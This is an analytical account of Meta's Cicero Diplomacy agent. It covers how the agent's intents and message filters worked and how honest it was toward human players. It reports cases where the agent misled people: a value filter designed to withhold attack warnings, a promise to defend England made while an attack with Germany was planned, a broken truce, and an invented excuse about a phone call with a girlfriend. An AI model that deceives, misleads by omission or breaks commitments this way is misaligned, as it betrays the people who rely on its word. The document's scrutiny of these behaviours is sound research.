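The action selected by the choice rule becomes Cicero's part of the intent for the current turn. The planner doesn't change it to suit the player who will read the message. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this design to help Cicero coordinate and to keep its messages consistent with its moves, though it risked giving an enemy useful information. This choice alone doesn't determine whether Cicero was honest.

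The recipient's part of the intent is a proposal. To find it, the planner uses another language model, the imitation intent model, which predicts the intent of the next message a human would send in the conversation. The anchor policy, by contrast, predicts what people will actually play. The planner considers only actions that are at least a tenth as probable as the most probable action under both piKL and the imitation intent model. Among these, it picks the one with the highest expected score for Cicero, assuming Cicero plays its own chosen action.

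As an invented example, take Cicero as Italy, planning to move into Bulgaria and about to write to Austria.

| Austria's possible action | Probability under piKL | Probability under the imitation intent model | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold in Serbia | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Support Italy into Bulgaria | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Leave Trieste undefended | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Make an unusual but strong attack on Turkey | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

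A move must have a probability of at least 0.05 under piKL and 0.04 under the imitation intent model. Leaving Trieste undefended would suit Cicero best, but it fails the piKL test because it is bad for Austria. The attack on Turkey fails the imitation test because people rarely suggest it in such a conversation, and the dialogue model would have had few training examples of messages about it. Holding in Serbia and supporting Italy both pass, and Cicero puts the support in the intent because it is worth more to Cicero.

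The intent thus contains Austria's support even though the planner rates it only half as likely as holding. Cicero's forecast is the full set of probabilities in the piKL column, which the planner used in choosing the move to Bulgaria, so someone reading the logs would be wrong to take the intent as the forecast. If no action passes both tests, the planner uses the imitation intent model's top choice. Before planning starts, it also adds one action sampled from this model to the options of Cicero and the recipient, so that the options include at least one that suits the conversation.

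The order of these steps limits what Cicero can propose. It chooses its own action before the recipient's, so it proposes a joint plan only if its own half already looks best against what the others will probably do. Cicero may never propose a plan that helps only after both players have agreed to it, unless the other player suggests it first and so changes the anchor policy.

For later turns, up to the next movement turn, the planner gives both players' current orders to the imitation intent model instead of planning. The model fills in the most likely continuation one step at a time. Bakhtin and colleagues did this to save time, and because the future board was too uncertain for careful choices to help much. So if Cicero discusses an attack next spring, its message reflects what people usually plan in such a position, and the value network has not compared the attack with the alternatives.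 When spring comes, the planner starts again, and the earlier orders influence it only through the effect of the conversation about them on the anchor policy.

### Replanning with a clock running

Cicero normally recomputed its intents after every message, because each one changed the conversation and with it the anchor policy. It also used its intents to help decide whom to write to. If its first plan of the turn had Cicero and another player helping each other's units, or attacking the same opponent, Cicero tried to send that player at least one message. After the first two years of a game, at least one player met this condition on 65.5% of turns.

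Cicero sent and received 292 messages in an average game. Over 16 turns with five minutes of negotiation each, that is about one message every 16 seconds. Generating a message took 10 to 30 seconds, so if Cicero had started again every time a message arrived, it might never have finished writing one.

Meta therefore gave each of the six recipients a separate machine, and used one more to keep Cicero's orders up to date. A recipient's machine interrupted its work only when that recipient sent a message. As a shortcut, Cicero used the same intent for several messages in a row if no new message had arrived. If it had already written to someone that turn, it also kept its earlier list of options and sampled only 10 more actions for itself and for each player who had written since.

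The machines worked independently, so their plans could briefly differ. Suppose Cicero is playing Turkey and is writing to Austria about an attack on Russia when Russia offers peace. The machine that handles the orders takes the offer into account and may call off the attack, while the machine writing to Austria finishes its message using the old plan. The message can then match its intent but describe an attack that Cicero has just dropped. To check a message against Cicero's plan, a reader therefore needs both the intent from the machine that wrote it and the orders Cicero was planning at that moment.

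## How closely the messages followed their intents

Cicero's dialogue model could write a message that didn't fit its intent, even when the intent was well chosen. Correspondence is agreement between a message's content and the intent the planner supplied for it. Suppose England's intent includes NTH S BEL - HOL, the order for its fleet in the North Sea to support France's army into Holland. "I'll support you into Holland" corresponds to this intent, and "My fleet is staying put this turn" contradicts it. "Good luck!" can't contradict it because it gives no information about England's orders.

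A message that matched its intent when Cicero wrote it still counts as corresponding if Cicero later changes its plan, though the person playing France may feel cheated.

### Three plans for one position

Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect of intents with a single position in which Cicero plays England. They gave the dialogue model three plans and had it write to France, Germany and Russia under each.

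| England's plan | Message to France | Message to Germany | Message to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy an army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway without threatening Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support for the convoy to Belgium | Mentions a chance at Belgium and asks for help into Denmark next year |
| Convoy an army to Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces the convoy to Norway and the move to the Barents Sea | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |
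| Convoy an army to Norway and support France into Belgium, to keep Germany out | Offers support into Belgium | Asks whether Germany will bounce Russia | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |

England's messages to France change with its plans, as they should. England asks for support into Belgium when it plans to move there itself, and offers support when it plans to help France move in. But the two messages to Russia about Norway are identical, although only one of the plans includes an attack on Russia. Both messages match their intents, since England does plan to put an army in Norway, but the one sent when England plans to attack leaves out what matters most to Russia.

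The dialogue model also added details of its own. When it offered France support, it wrote that England would otherwise "probably poke Hol" (Holland), a fallback that isn't in the plan as Bakhtin and colleagues describe it.

### What two experts found

Two expert Diplomacy players rated messages written for 126 situations from human games, to measure how often the messages matched their plans, which three hand-picked plans can't show. They marked whether each message was consistent with the state of the game, whether it was consistent with the agent's plan, and whether it was notably good compared with what an average human would write. The messages came from Cicero's dialogue model and two weaker versions, one without intents and one with neither intents nor information about the game, only the conversation.

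| Dialogue model | Consistent with the game | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| With information about the game | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| With information about the game and intents (Cicero) | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

Out of 126 messages, the number inconsistent with the plan fell from 30 to 21 when the model had information about the game, and adding intents cut it by more than half, to 9. Intents made little difference to consistency with the game. Only four more messages were consistent, which could easily be chance. On Reddit, MetaAI_Official cited these ratings as showing that a model without intents writes messages inconsistent with both the game and the plan. But nearly all of the improvement in consistency with the game came from giving the model the board and the recent orders.

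A model with no access to the plan was still consistent with it 76% of the time, because a message that mentions no moves can hardly contradict a plan, and because the planner favours moves that people tend to make, which a model trained on human messages will often discuss anyway. The best evidence that the intents worked is therefore the rise from 83% to 93%, since the 93% alone overstates their effect.

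Both raters co-wrote the paper. They knew that a model had written every message, but not which version had written which. This makes the comparison between versions more reliable than the percentages, because a lenient rater would have been lenient toward all three. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how often the two raters agreed. The sample is also small. With 117 successes in 126, a standard 95% confidence interval for Cicero's rate runs from about 87% to 96%.

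The raters also chose the situations, for "interestingness". Interesting positions probably lead to more talk about specific moves than ordinary turns do, and so to more chances of a contradiction. On the other hand, people wrote all the earlier messages in these conversations. In a real game, the dialogue model's input also included its own earlier messages, which it tended to imitate, so one incoherent message made another more likely. The rate in real games could therefore have been higher or lower than 93%.

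### Why perplexity hardly changed

The intents had a much smaller effect on perplexity, which fell from 7.94 to 7.70 when the researchers added them. To see how small, take the logarithm in base 2, which converts perplexity into bits per token:

log₂ 7.94 − log₂ 7.70 ≈ 2.989 − 2.945 ≈ 0.044.

A gain of one bit means the model gives twice as much probability to the token the person wrote. A gain of 0.044 bits means it gives about 3% more.

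This is an average over every token, though, and most tokens don't depend on the plan. In "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then", a reader who knows English and the conversation could guess nearly everything except "North". If the intent raises the probability of that word from 0.3 to 0.9, as in the earlier example, the gain is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If one token in 36 is like this and the intent makes no difference to the other 35, the average gain is 1.58/36, or 0.044 bits. The whole improvement could come from a few words that name moves, which are the words the planner needs to control.

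The same average could also come from a 3% improvement on every token, which would give the planner almost no control. Perplexity can't distinguish between these two cases, but the expert ratings can, at least roughly, and they suggest the improvement was concentrated on the tokens that mattered.

The perplexity test was also easier than a real game in one respect, because its intents were inferred from the same messages that the dialogue model had to predict. In a real game, the planner's intents might describe moves that a person in that conversation would never have brought up.

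### Filtering out contradictions

Because the dialogue model sometimes ignored its intent, Cicero tested each candidate message before sending it. The test uses a model that predicts a player's action from the board and the dialogue. Let a be Cicero's intended action for the current turn, x the game and the dialogue so far, and y the candidate message. The filter calculates the change in the action's probability if Cicero sends the message,

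Δ = P(a | x, y) − P(a | x),

and drops the message if Δ is below −0.005.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a probability of 20% to England's intended action, which includes supporting France into Holland. After "I'll support you into Holland", the probability might rise to 35%, and the message passes. After "My fleet is staying put this turn", it might fall to 4%, so that Δ is −0.16 and Cicero drops the message. The filter relies on what the prediction model has learned from human games about which actions follow which messages, so it never has to translate the English into orders and compare them one by one. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the filter as a way of choosing messages that strengthen the other player's impression that Cicero will do what it intends.

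The filter checks a message against only one part of the intent, the sender's action for the current turn. It ignores the recipient's action and both players' later turns. Suppose Cicero, playing Italy, planned to ask Austria for support into Bulgaria, but the dialogue model asked for support into Greece. The filter would reject the message only if it also made Italy's own orders look less likely.

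The threshold causes a further problem if Δ is a plain difference between probabilities, as the description suggests. An action that starts with a probability below 0.005 can't lose 0.005, so no message about it can fail the test, however badly the message contradicts the plan. A player with many units has many similar actions to choose from, so probabilities this low may not be rare. They are most likely when Cicero plans something few people would do, which is when a reader of its messages would especially want the check to work.

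### How many mismatches remained

To set the threshold, the researchers used 1,013 messages from five games between an early version of the agent and people. Annotators found a mismatch between message and intent in 20 of them. The filter's area under the curve (AUC) on these messages was 78%, meaning it would score a randomly chosen mismatched message as worse than a randomly chosen other message 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With the threshold at −0.005, the filter caught 65% of the mismatches but also dropped 24% of the other messages. These percentages imply roughly the following counts.

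| | Dropped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the intent | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| No mismatch | 238 | 755 | 993 |
| Total | 251 | 762 | 1,013 |

Before filtering, 2.0% of the messages did not match their intents. Afterwards, 7 of 762 did not, or 0.9%. The filter cut the mismatch rate by about half, but only about 5% of the messages it dropped were mismatches. Matching messages outnumbered mismatches by about 50 to 1, so even a moderate rate of false alarms made the filter drop far more matching messages than mismatches.

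After a false alarm, Cicero could generate another message, although that took time it didn't always have in a five-minute turn. A Diplomacy expert who analysed the filter in five self-play games found that most of the messages it dropped weren't clear contradictions, but that they tended to be bad dialogue or "generic waffle", so Cicero lost little by not sending them. The expert also found no case where the filter had blocked a contradiction that would have helped Cicero.

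The 65% recall is uncertain because it comes from only 20 mismatches. Its 95% interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so the filter could miss between 4 and 11 of every 20. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same messages on which they reported its performance, which usually makes a filter look somewhat better than it will be on new ones. Meta told the public that Cicero filters its messages to "ensure consistency with our intents", but "ensure" is too strong for a filter that missed about a third of the mismatches in its own calibration set. MetaAI_Official was more accurate on Reddit, writing that the filter removes "the most egregious cases".

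In the live games, the filter dropped 18.78% of the messages that the dialogue model generated, but that isn't the rate at which Cicero contradicted its plans. If the filter was as imprecise as in the calibration games, about 19 in 20 of the dropped messages didn't contradict anything.

The two initial error rates, 7% and 2%, don't show whether the agent improved or got worse, because they were measured on different kinds of messages. The 7% comes from the 9 failures in the expert ratings, where the raters had picked interesting positions and saw unfiltered messages. The 2% comes from whole games by an early version of the agent, and those games would have included greetings, small talk and quick replies that can't contradict a plan. The instructions to the annotators may have differed too, since "consistent with the plan" is a broader test than a mismatch between a message and the intent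 supplied for it.

The choice matters a good deal for the 40 league games, in which Cicero sent 5,277 messages. If 0.9% of them were mismatches, there were about 48, or slightly more than one per game. If the filter had worked equally well on the 126 rated messages, about 3 of the 9 failures would have got through along with 89 of the others, a rate of 3.4%. At that rate, the league games would have had about 180 mismatches, or between four and five per game. Bakhtin and colleagues published no rate for the messages Cicero sent in the league. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, an outside study of 24 later games, detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans. That figure can't replace the missing rate, because the study compared messages with final orders instead of intents, and only about half of the cases its detector flagged were real.

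### Nonsense, and a contradiction about Venice

Cicero's messages probably contradicted its plan less often than they failed to make sense. In 11 games from Cicero's development, annotators marked about a quarter of the messages (444 of 1,810) as nonsense. To catch these, Meta trained 16 classifiers to tell real human messages from spoiled ones. The researchers spoiled some messages by changing details, such as "Move to Paris this turn" to "Move to Picardy this turn". They also removed recent messages from the conversation so that a sensible reply no longer followed from what came before, and had a weaker language model without access to the game fill in blanks. Some classifiers specialised in mistakes the dialogue model often made, such as miscounting units or giving a bad reason after "because".

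Cicero dropped a message if any of the 16 classifiers gave it a probability of being nonsense above that classifier's threshold. This filter caught 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 annotated messages. In live games it removed 53% of the messages the dialogue model wrote, so Cicero needed about two attempts for each message that passed.

These classifiers may also have reduced mismatches between messages and intents further than the correspondence filter did alone. Twelve of them had the intents among their inputs, and a message that names Picardy when the intent has an order to Paris looks much like the spoiled examples they trained on. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report the classifiers' effect on mismatches.

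A filter can also improve correspondence unhelpfully by favouring messages, such as "Ok", that are too vague to contradict anything. The researchers checked the nonsense classifiers for this and found that median message length fell by 7.3%, and by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters, so the classifiers don't seem to have pushed Cicero far toward empty replies. There is no similar measurement for the correspondence filter, though the expert's comment about waffle suggests that it dropped vague messages too.

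Some contradictions got past all the filters. In a test game, Cicero played Austria and one of the paper's authors played Italy. Cicero asked whether Italy could move its army from Venice to Piedmont and bring another from Apulia to Venice. Italy replied that this was already the plan. Later, Cicero wrote, "I'm not a fan of the move to Venice", and asked whether Italy was going to hold there. Italy answered, "You suggested I move to Venice!"

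The correspondence filter was unlikely to stop this message because it checks whether Cicero's own orders have become less likely, and the message concerned Italy's army. The message also contradicted an earlier one, but the filter compares each message only with the current intent. One of the 16 classifiers checked for replies that didn't fit the conversation, but it dropped only 1.2% of messages in live games. Bakhtin and colleagues don't give the intents behind the two messages about Venice, so both may have matched their intents. The plan may have called for Italy to be in Venice when Cicero wrote the first message but not when it wrote the second.

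## Whether a message that matches its intent is honest

A message can match its intent and still mislead. Cicero, playing England, asked Russia about Norway while also planning to enter the Barents Sea. The question matched Cicero's intent, but a person playing Russia could easily have concluded that England wanted nothing beyond Norway.

Players call several different things dishonest. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, made to deceive the listener. A broken commitment is a stated or agreed order that the speaker doesn't submit, whatever the reason, so a player who promises support and then changes their mind breaks a commitment without having lied. A misleading omission leaves out something important, so that true statements produce a false belief. An ungrounded claim is one the speaker has no information to support, though it might turn out to be true. An example is "Italy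 is building fleets next year" from a player who has no idea what Italy will build.

The definition of a lie is awkward to apply to Cicero because it requires a belief, and the nearest thing Cicero has is a plan. If the planner has chosen to attack Belgium and the message promises to support Belgium, the message contradicts the plan. Park and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition covers any regular pattern of behaviour that would count as deceptive in a person, so a program without beliefs can deceive, even if all its messages matched its plans when it sent them. Much of the argument about Cicero comes from this difference in definitions, because Meta's team mostly talked about what the agent intended, and its critics about what happened to the other players.

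### Four routes to a false belief

Cicero could mislead another player in at least four ways, and each would look different to someone reading the logs.

| Route | Invented example, with Cicero as England | What the logs would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The wording departs from the intent | Cicero plans to attack Belgium, and the dialogue model promises to support it | A message that contradicts its own intent |
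| The message fits but withholds | Cicero asks Russia about Norway and leaves out the Barents Sea | A message that agrees with its intent, and an attack elsewhere in the same intent |
| The plan changes after the promise | Cicero promises France support into Holland, then replans and sends the fleet to Denmark | A message that agrees with its own intent but not with a later one |
| The message concerns something no intent covers | Cicero tells Germany that it slept badly | No orders to compare the message with |

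Matching messages more closely to intents would help with only the first of these. The filters described in the last section reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

Cicero's plans changed routinely because it normally recomputed its intents whenever it sent or received a message. A considerate human player who had to drop a promise might warn the ally relying on it, but Cicero had no rule for doing this. Bakhtin and colleagues used a separate model to decide when to write and to whom, and its inputs included the conversations and the board but not the intents. Cicero also had a rule that made it write to players it planned to cooperate with. This rule used only the intents from its first plan of the turn, so cancelling a promise later in the turn did not by itself prompt a message to the ally.

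Plenty of ordinary Diplomacy talk also falls outside the intents, which contain orders only up to the next movement turn. A promise to stay out of Galicia for the rest of the game is consistent with any intent that has no order to Galicia, even though the intent doesn't cover the following year. Reasons, feelings and reports of what another player said aren't orders, so the dialogue model had to supply them itself.

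### The value filter

Meta built a filter that encouraged omission, so omission wasn't only a side effect of short messages. This value filter removes messages that would hurt Cicero's position too much. Bakhtin and colleagues compare telling a player that you plan to attack them with announcing in rock-paper-scissors that you are going to play rock.

The filter starts with eight candidate messages. It adds each one to the conversation in turn and has the anchor policy predict again what people would do. It then runs piKL to predict how the recipient would act after reading the message. The message's value is Cicero's expected score if it plays its intended action against that prediction. If the highest and lowest of the eight values differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero drops the three messages with the lowest values and picks at random from the other five. When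 Cicero is doing badly and the lowest value is below 0.07, about half an average player's share, the factor of 1.1 is the easier condition to meet.

Suppose England is about to attack Russia in the Barents Sea, and three of its eight candidate messages mention the attack. (The numbers here are invented.) If Russia read any of those three, it would probably defend itself, and England's expected score would be 0.150. If Russia read any of the other five, which mention only Norway, England's expected score would be 0.160. The 0.010 difference is large enough to trigger the filter, which drops all three warnings. The chance that Russia learns of the attack from this message falls from three in eight to zero. Every candidate was true and matched its intent, so comparing the message Cicero sent with its intent would reveal nothing wrong.

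The filter can also make a false message more likely. Suppose that one of the eight messages promises to stay out of the Barents Sea, and that the correspondence filter has missed the contradiction. If Russia would believe the promise and move its fleet away, the message gets a high value, so it survives and its chance of being sent rises from one in eight to one in five. piKL reduces this risk somewhat by assuming that the recipient also considers its own interests. A promise that would persuade Russia to do something foolish therefore gains less than it would if the filter assumed that people believe whatever they read. But the filter measures only how a message affects Cicero's score and doesn't separately check whether the message is true.

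Meta set the thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. These are the situations where the choice of message most affects the outcome, so they probably include many in which a human player would be tempted to keep quiet. In 127 test situations, Diplomacy experts who had a preference chose the accepted message over the filtered one 62% of the time. They were judging which message was better for a player to send, not which was more candid.

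Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans at a classic board game* quotes Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, as saying that deception "exists on a spectrum" and that the team was filtering out its most extreme forms. He also acknowledged that in some situations "the bot will strategically leave out information".

Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, described the same behaviour somewhat differently in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. He said that Cicero "learned on its own" not to volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly. The claim that it learned this on its own is hard to reconcile with the design, since the team wrote the value filter and never trained the dialogue model on the results of its messages. The model may also have learned some reticence from human players, who seldom announce their attacks.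 The filter could drop an honest answer to a direct question just as it drops a warning, and Goff gave no figures for how often Cicero answered truthfully.

Goff also told Vice that Cicero did better even when it "just straight out said it was attacking". If so, the leaks that the value filter was meant to prevent may have done less harm than the team feared. This is plausible for a player who faces the same people repeatedly and has a reputation to protect. It is less obvious in an anonymous league, though an ally who catches Cicero in a lie can still turn against it for the rest of the game.

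### What Meta claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they reached human-level performance by controlling the dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They also say that basing messages on the action Cicero intends to play "maximizes Cicero's honesty". These claims reflect a real constraint, which is that Cicero's planner never gave the dialogue model a decoy plan for its own current orders. A design without this constraint could search for the false plan that would get the best response from the other player when announced.

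Their public statements went further. In a tweet quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, Mike Lewis described Cicero as "designed to never intentionally backstab", but added that "sometimes it changes its mind…". On Reddit, MetaAI_Official wrote that the agent "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents", though it might not follow through on what it had discussed. Goff added that it only "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and later "genuinely" changed its plan. Meta AI promoted the agent's "use of honesty" on the project's website. Vice reported, without the qualifications, that Cicero "does not lie".

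These statements depend on the word "intentionally", and they are mostly right about the planner, which had no step for inventing a false story. "By accident" fits the dialogue model's errors and perhaps the changes of plan, but not the omissions, because Meta designed the value filter to produce them. Honesty also wasn't among the planner's goals. In another Reddit answer, Brown wrote through MetaAI_Official that Cicero "always tries to maximize its own score", with a penalty for departing from human-like play. Under the choice rule, that penalty favors keeping a promise only to the extent that people usually keep similar promises.

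### The cases found in the transcripts

Park and colleagues went through transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that Meta's account was untrue. They report premeditated deception, broken deals and "bald-faced lies".

Park and colleagues take their main example from a game in which Cicero, playing as France, finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Cicero and Germany agreed to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero didn't just change its mind after promising to defend England, because it had already planned the betrayal with Germany.

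*We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Cicero's honesty should be judged by whether its messages and moves together look deceptive and harm another player, and that by this standard it lied a lot. The post accepts that each message could technically have matched Cicero's intent when it was sent, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. On that reading, Cicero planned to attack when it wrote to Germany, to support England when it wrote to England, and to attack again by the time it returned to Germany. Even its remark to Germany that "England thinks I'm supporting him" could refer to a plan it had since dropped.

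The double reversal is slightly less far-fetched than it sounds, because the machines that handled different recipients could briefly have different plans. There are at least three other possible explanations. The plan may have been to attack all along, and the dialogue model may have failed to follow it, producing instead the reassurance a human player would offer England at such a moment. The promise may have concerned a later turn that the intent didn't cover. Or the value filter may have removed messages to England that were more candid and left the reassuring one.

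The transcript alone can't settle which of these explanations is right, because it leaves out the intent behind each message and the orders Cicero was planning at the time. If the intent behind the promise included a French unit supporting England's fleet in the North Sea, the plan changed afterwards. If it included France supporting a German move into the North Sea, the wording departed from the intent. The eight candidate messages and their values, also missing from the transcript, would show whether the filter played a part.

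"Premeditated" is harder to defend as a description of what the program computed. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and didn't model its effect on relationships over the whole game. No part of the planner worked out how to win England's trust first and use it later. The closest thing was the value filter, which could favour a reassuring message because England would respond by leaving a region undefended. The filter assessed each message separately, but a series of such messages could look very much like a scheme. The result would be the same for the person playing England, but a developer trying to prevent it would need to know which part of the program was responsible.

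The LessWrong post also explains why "it changed its mind" is a weak excuse even when it's true. Suppose two people agree to share a flat, and one signs a lease somewhere else but lets the other keep believing in the arrangement. That is deception. If that person had instead agreed sincerely and then got a job in a different city, it would be a change of mind, but we would still expect them to tell the other promptly. Cicero's defenders can argue that it resembled the sincere person when it made its promises. They can't easily argue that it met the expectation to tell others promptly, since a change of plan did not prompt it to warn anyone.

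### A truce with Russia and a phone call

In another case, Cicero, playing Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with a person playing Russia, then attacked. When Russia asked why, Cicero wrote that it had thought Russia "would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab" Austria. Park and colleagues treat this as a betrayal, and Cicero did break the agreement. Cicero most likely changed its plan, since an attack can become advantageous several turns after a truce. The agreement may also have extended beyond the turns that the original intent covered, in which case Cicero never had a plan to keep or break it.

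Cicero's explanation is a separate problem, because the dialogue model had no access to the planner's reason for attacking. It received only the intent, in which the Russian orders were a proposal to Russia rather than a forecast. The planner did predict Russia's moves, so the logs could show whether it rated a Russian attack as likely. But if the reason the dialogue model gave was correct, the model had inferred it from the board and the conversation. The same applies to the apologies and tactical explanations that, according to Vice, a Meta video presented as a way for Cicero to stay on good terms with players it had attacked.

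Park and colleagues also describe Cicero, playing France, agreeing with England to keep both their units out of a demilitarized zone, and soon afterwards proposing to Germany that the two of them attack England. A commenter quoted in the LessWrong post suggests that when Cicero writes "I will keep Gal a DMZ", it may not be making a commitment, only using the phrase that successful players tend to use in that position. That fairly describes how the dialogue model learned the phrase, but people also learn such phrases from other people, and the listener still takes it as a promise. The promise to England matched Cicero's plan for that turn if its intent when it agreed contained no order into the zone, and was false from the start if the intent already contained one.

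After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues cite Emily Dinan, one of the developers, for this exchange. The answer did not result from a change of plan, and no order in the game could have made it true. The dialogue model had learned from people, and it produced the kind of excuse a person might give.

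Meta knew about this weakness. Bakhtin and colleagues blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", to stop the model from making claims about its personal life, other games or problems with the website. But a list can't cover every excuse. The claim about the call was plainly false, so there is little need to check the logs, which would show that the intent had nothing to do with the call. Park and colleagues suggest that the claim may have helped Cicero by making it seem more human. An invented private life also helped maintain the false impression that Cicero was a person, which Meta wanted to preserve during the experiment.

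These cases refute the claim that Cicero never misled anyone, but they can't show how often it did, because Park and colleagues were looking for examples of deception and chose clear ones.

### Twenty-four games with people who knew

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* provides counts from 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Across all the games, humans filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them in advance that they would be facing a bot. Each turn allowed ten minutes for negotiation, twice as long as in Meta's league, and most games ended after 14 movement turns. The players and the copies of Cicero exchanged 27,665 messages.

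Before each negotiation, the human players entered the moves they were planning. They then marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. Nobody could ask Cicero to mark its own lies, so the study can't compare its rate of lying with the human rate. Instead, the researchers compared broken commitments. They trained a program to convert English messages into abstract meaning representation, a structured notation for who does what, and then to extract the orders. If player i tells player j that it will carry out an order a, and Aᵢ is the set of orders that i finally submits, then

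BC(a, Aᵢ) = 1 if a ∉ Aᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

Agreeing to someone else's proposal also counts as a commitment. The formula has no exception for honest mistakes or for a promise that the player openly takes back before the turn ends.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Detected broken commitments | Rate per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
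| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |

On these figures, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often per message as people did to one another. But Cicero also wrote more, and extra messages that contain no promises lower the rate per message. The first two rows allow a fairer comparison because they come from the same pairs of players. Cicero broke 53 detected commitments to its human partners and they broke 63 to it, so by this count it was only slightly more reliable than they were.

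The detector's errors make even that difference uncertain. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, about half of those it flagged were real broken commitments (precision 0.51), and it missed 29% of the real ones (recall 0.71). If these rates were the same for every kind of sender, Cicero's 53 flags would correspond to about 38 real cases (53 × 0.51/0.71), and the comparison between Cicero and people would stay the same.

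The program that read the messages may not have been equally precise for Cicero and for people, though. It might handle Cicero's style better than the way people write to each other. Suppose two-thirds of its flags on Cicero's messages were correct, but only one-third of its flags on human messages. Overall precision would be 0.52, close to the measured figure. Cicero would then have broken about 35 commitments in its 6,960 messages to people, and people about 12 in their 2,276 messages to each other. Both rates are about 0.5%, so the gap would disappear. Ruling this out would require separate precision figures for Cicero and for people.

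The detector seems to miss many of the lies that players reported. Players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, but the detector found only 63 broken commitments in the messages players sent to Cicero. Many lies concern alliances or other players and never name a move. In one example from the study, a human playing Italy accepted Turkey's offer of an alliance and then deceived Turkey, and the detector found nothing. The detector also looked back only one message to work out what someone had agreed to, so it could miss a promise that two players made over a long exchange.

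People also marked 45 messages to other humans as lies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports the rates of lies to Cicero and to humans as 3.7% and 0.6%, but it divides both counts by all 7,395 messages that people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for humans. People therefore lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as they lied to humans, not 6 times as often.

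Players marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies (1,005 of 6,960), compared with 7.1% of those from humans (162 of 2,276). These suspicions are poor evidence of deception. Of the 162 human messages that players marked, only five were among the 45 actual lies, and marking the same number at random would have caught about three. The players knew that a bot was present and became fairly good at recognising it, so they may have distrusted some messages because a machine sent them. Messages that made no sense or contradicted earlier ones could also have looked like lies.

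Jonathan May, one of the study's researchers, was harsher in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He called Cicero's messages over a game "garbage" and said they did not reflect what it was doing. The study's low rate of broken commitments doesn't support that criticism if it is about promised moves, even allowing for what the detector missed. His criticism better fits the rest of the messages, such as talk of alliances and long-term plans, which neither the detector nor Cicero's intents covered.

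The detector would also have trouble with most of the cases that Park and colleagues found. It can't detect that a message to Russia leaves out an attack, and Cicero's claim about a girlfriend doesn't concern an order. It might also miss the truce between Austria and Russia if Cicero had agreed to it several turns before the attack. It is most likely to catch the broken promise to defend England in the North Sea, if the program could turn that promise into a specific support order. A flag would then show that Cicero had not given the promised support, but not whether it had planned to when it wrote to England.

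## What the intents reveal about the agent and what they hide

Readers can use Cicero's logs to check whether it was planning to keep a promise when it made it, which a transcript alone leaves unclear. This is possible because Cicero is partly interpretable by design, meaning that its developers built it so that a list of orders people can read helps produce its behaviour.

### Building a readable step into a program

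Explaining a system after the fact means taking a finished output and working out, often with a second model, what might have produced it. Meta used intents both to explain messages in this way and to generate them. The intent model labelled human messages by inferring which orders fitted words a person had already written, so a wrong label did not change the message. During Cicero's own games, the planner supplied the orders first and the dialogue model wrote from them, which meant that a different intent could change what Cicero wrote.

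A system can also be controllable without being interpretable. Bakhtin and colleagues present the intents mainly as a means of control, and the dialogue model had other controls. One was the player rating, which influenced every message but can't explain why Cicero asked Austria rather than Turkey for help.

Researchers can also study a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. They might look for a pattern that appears when the dialogue model writes a false promise. This could uncover things the developers never thought to record, but researchers have to find the pattern and establish what it means. An order such as NTH S BEL - HOL, by contrast, already has a fixed meaning in the game.

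Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for decisions such as bail and parole instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Her main reason is that an explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a program that used only those could produce much the same scores. An approximation can therefore predict a program's outputs well and still be wrong about how the program reaches them.

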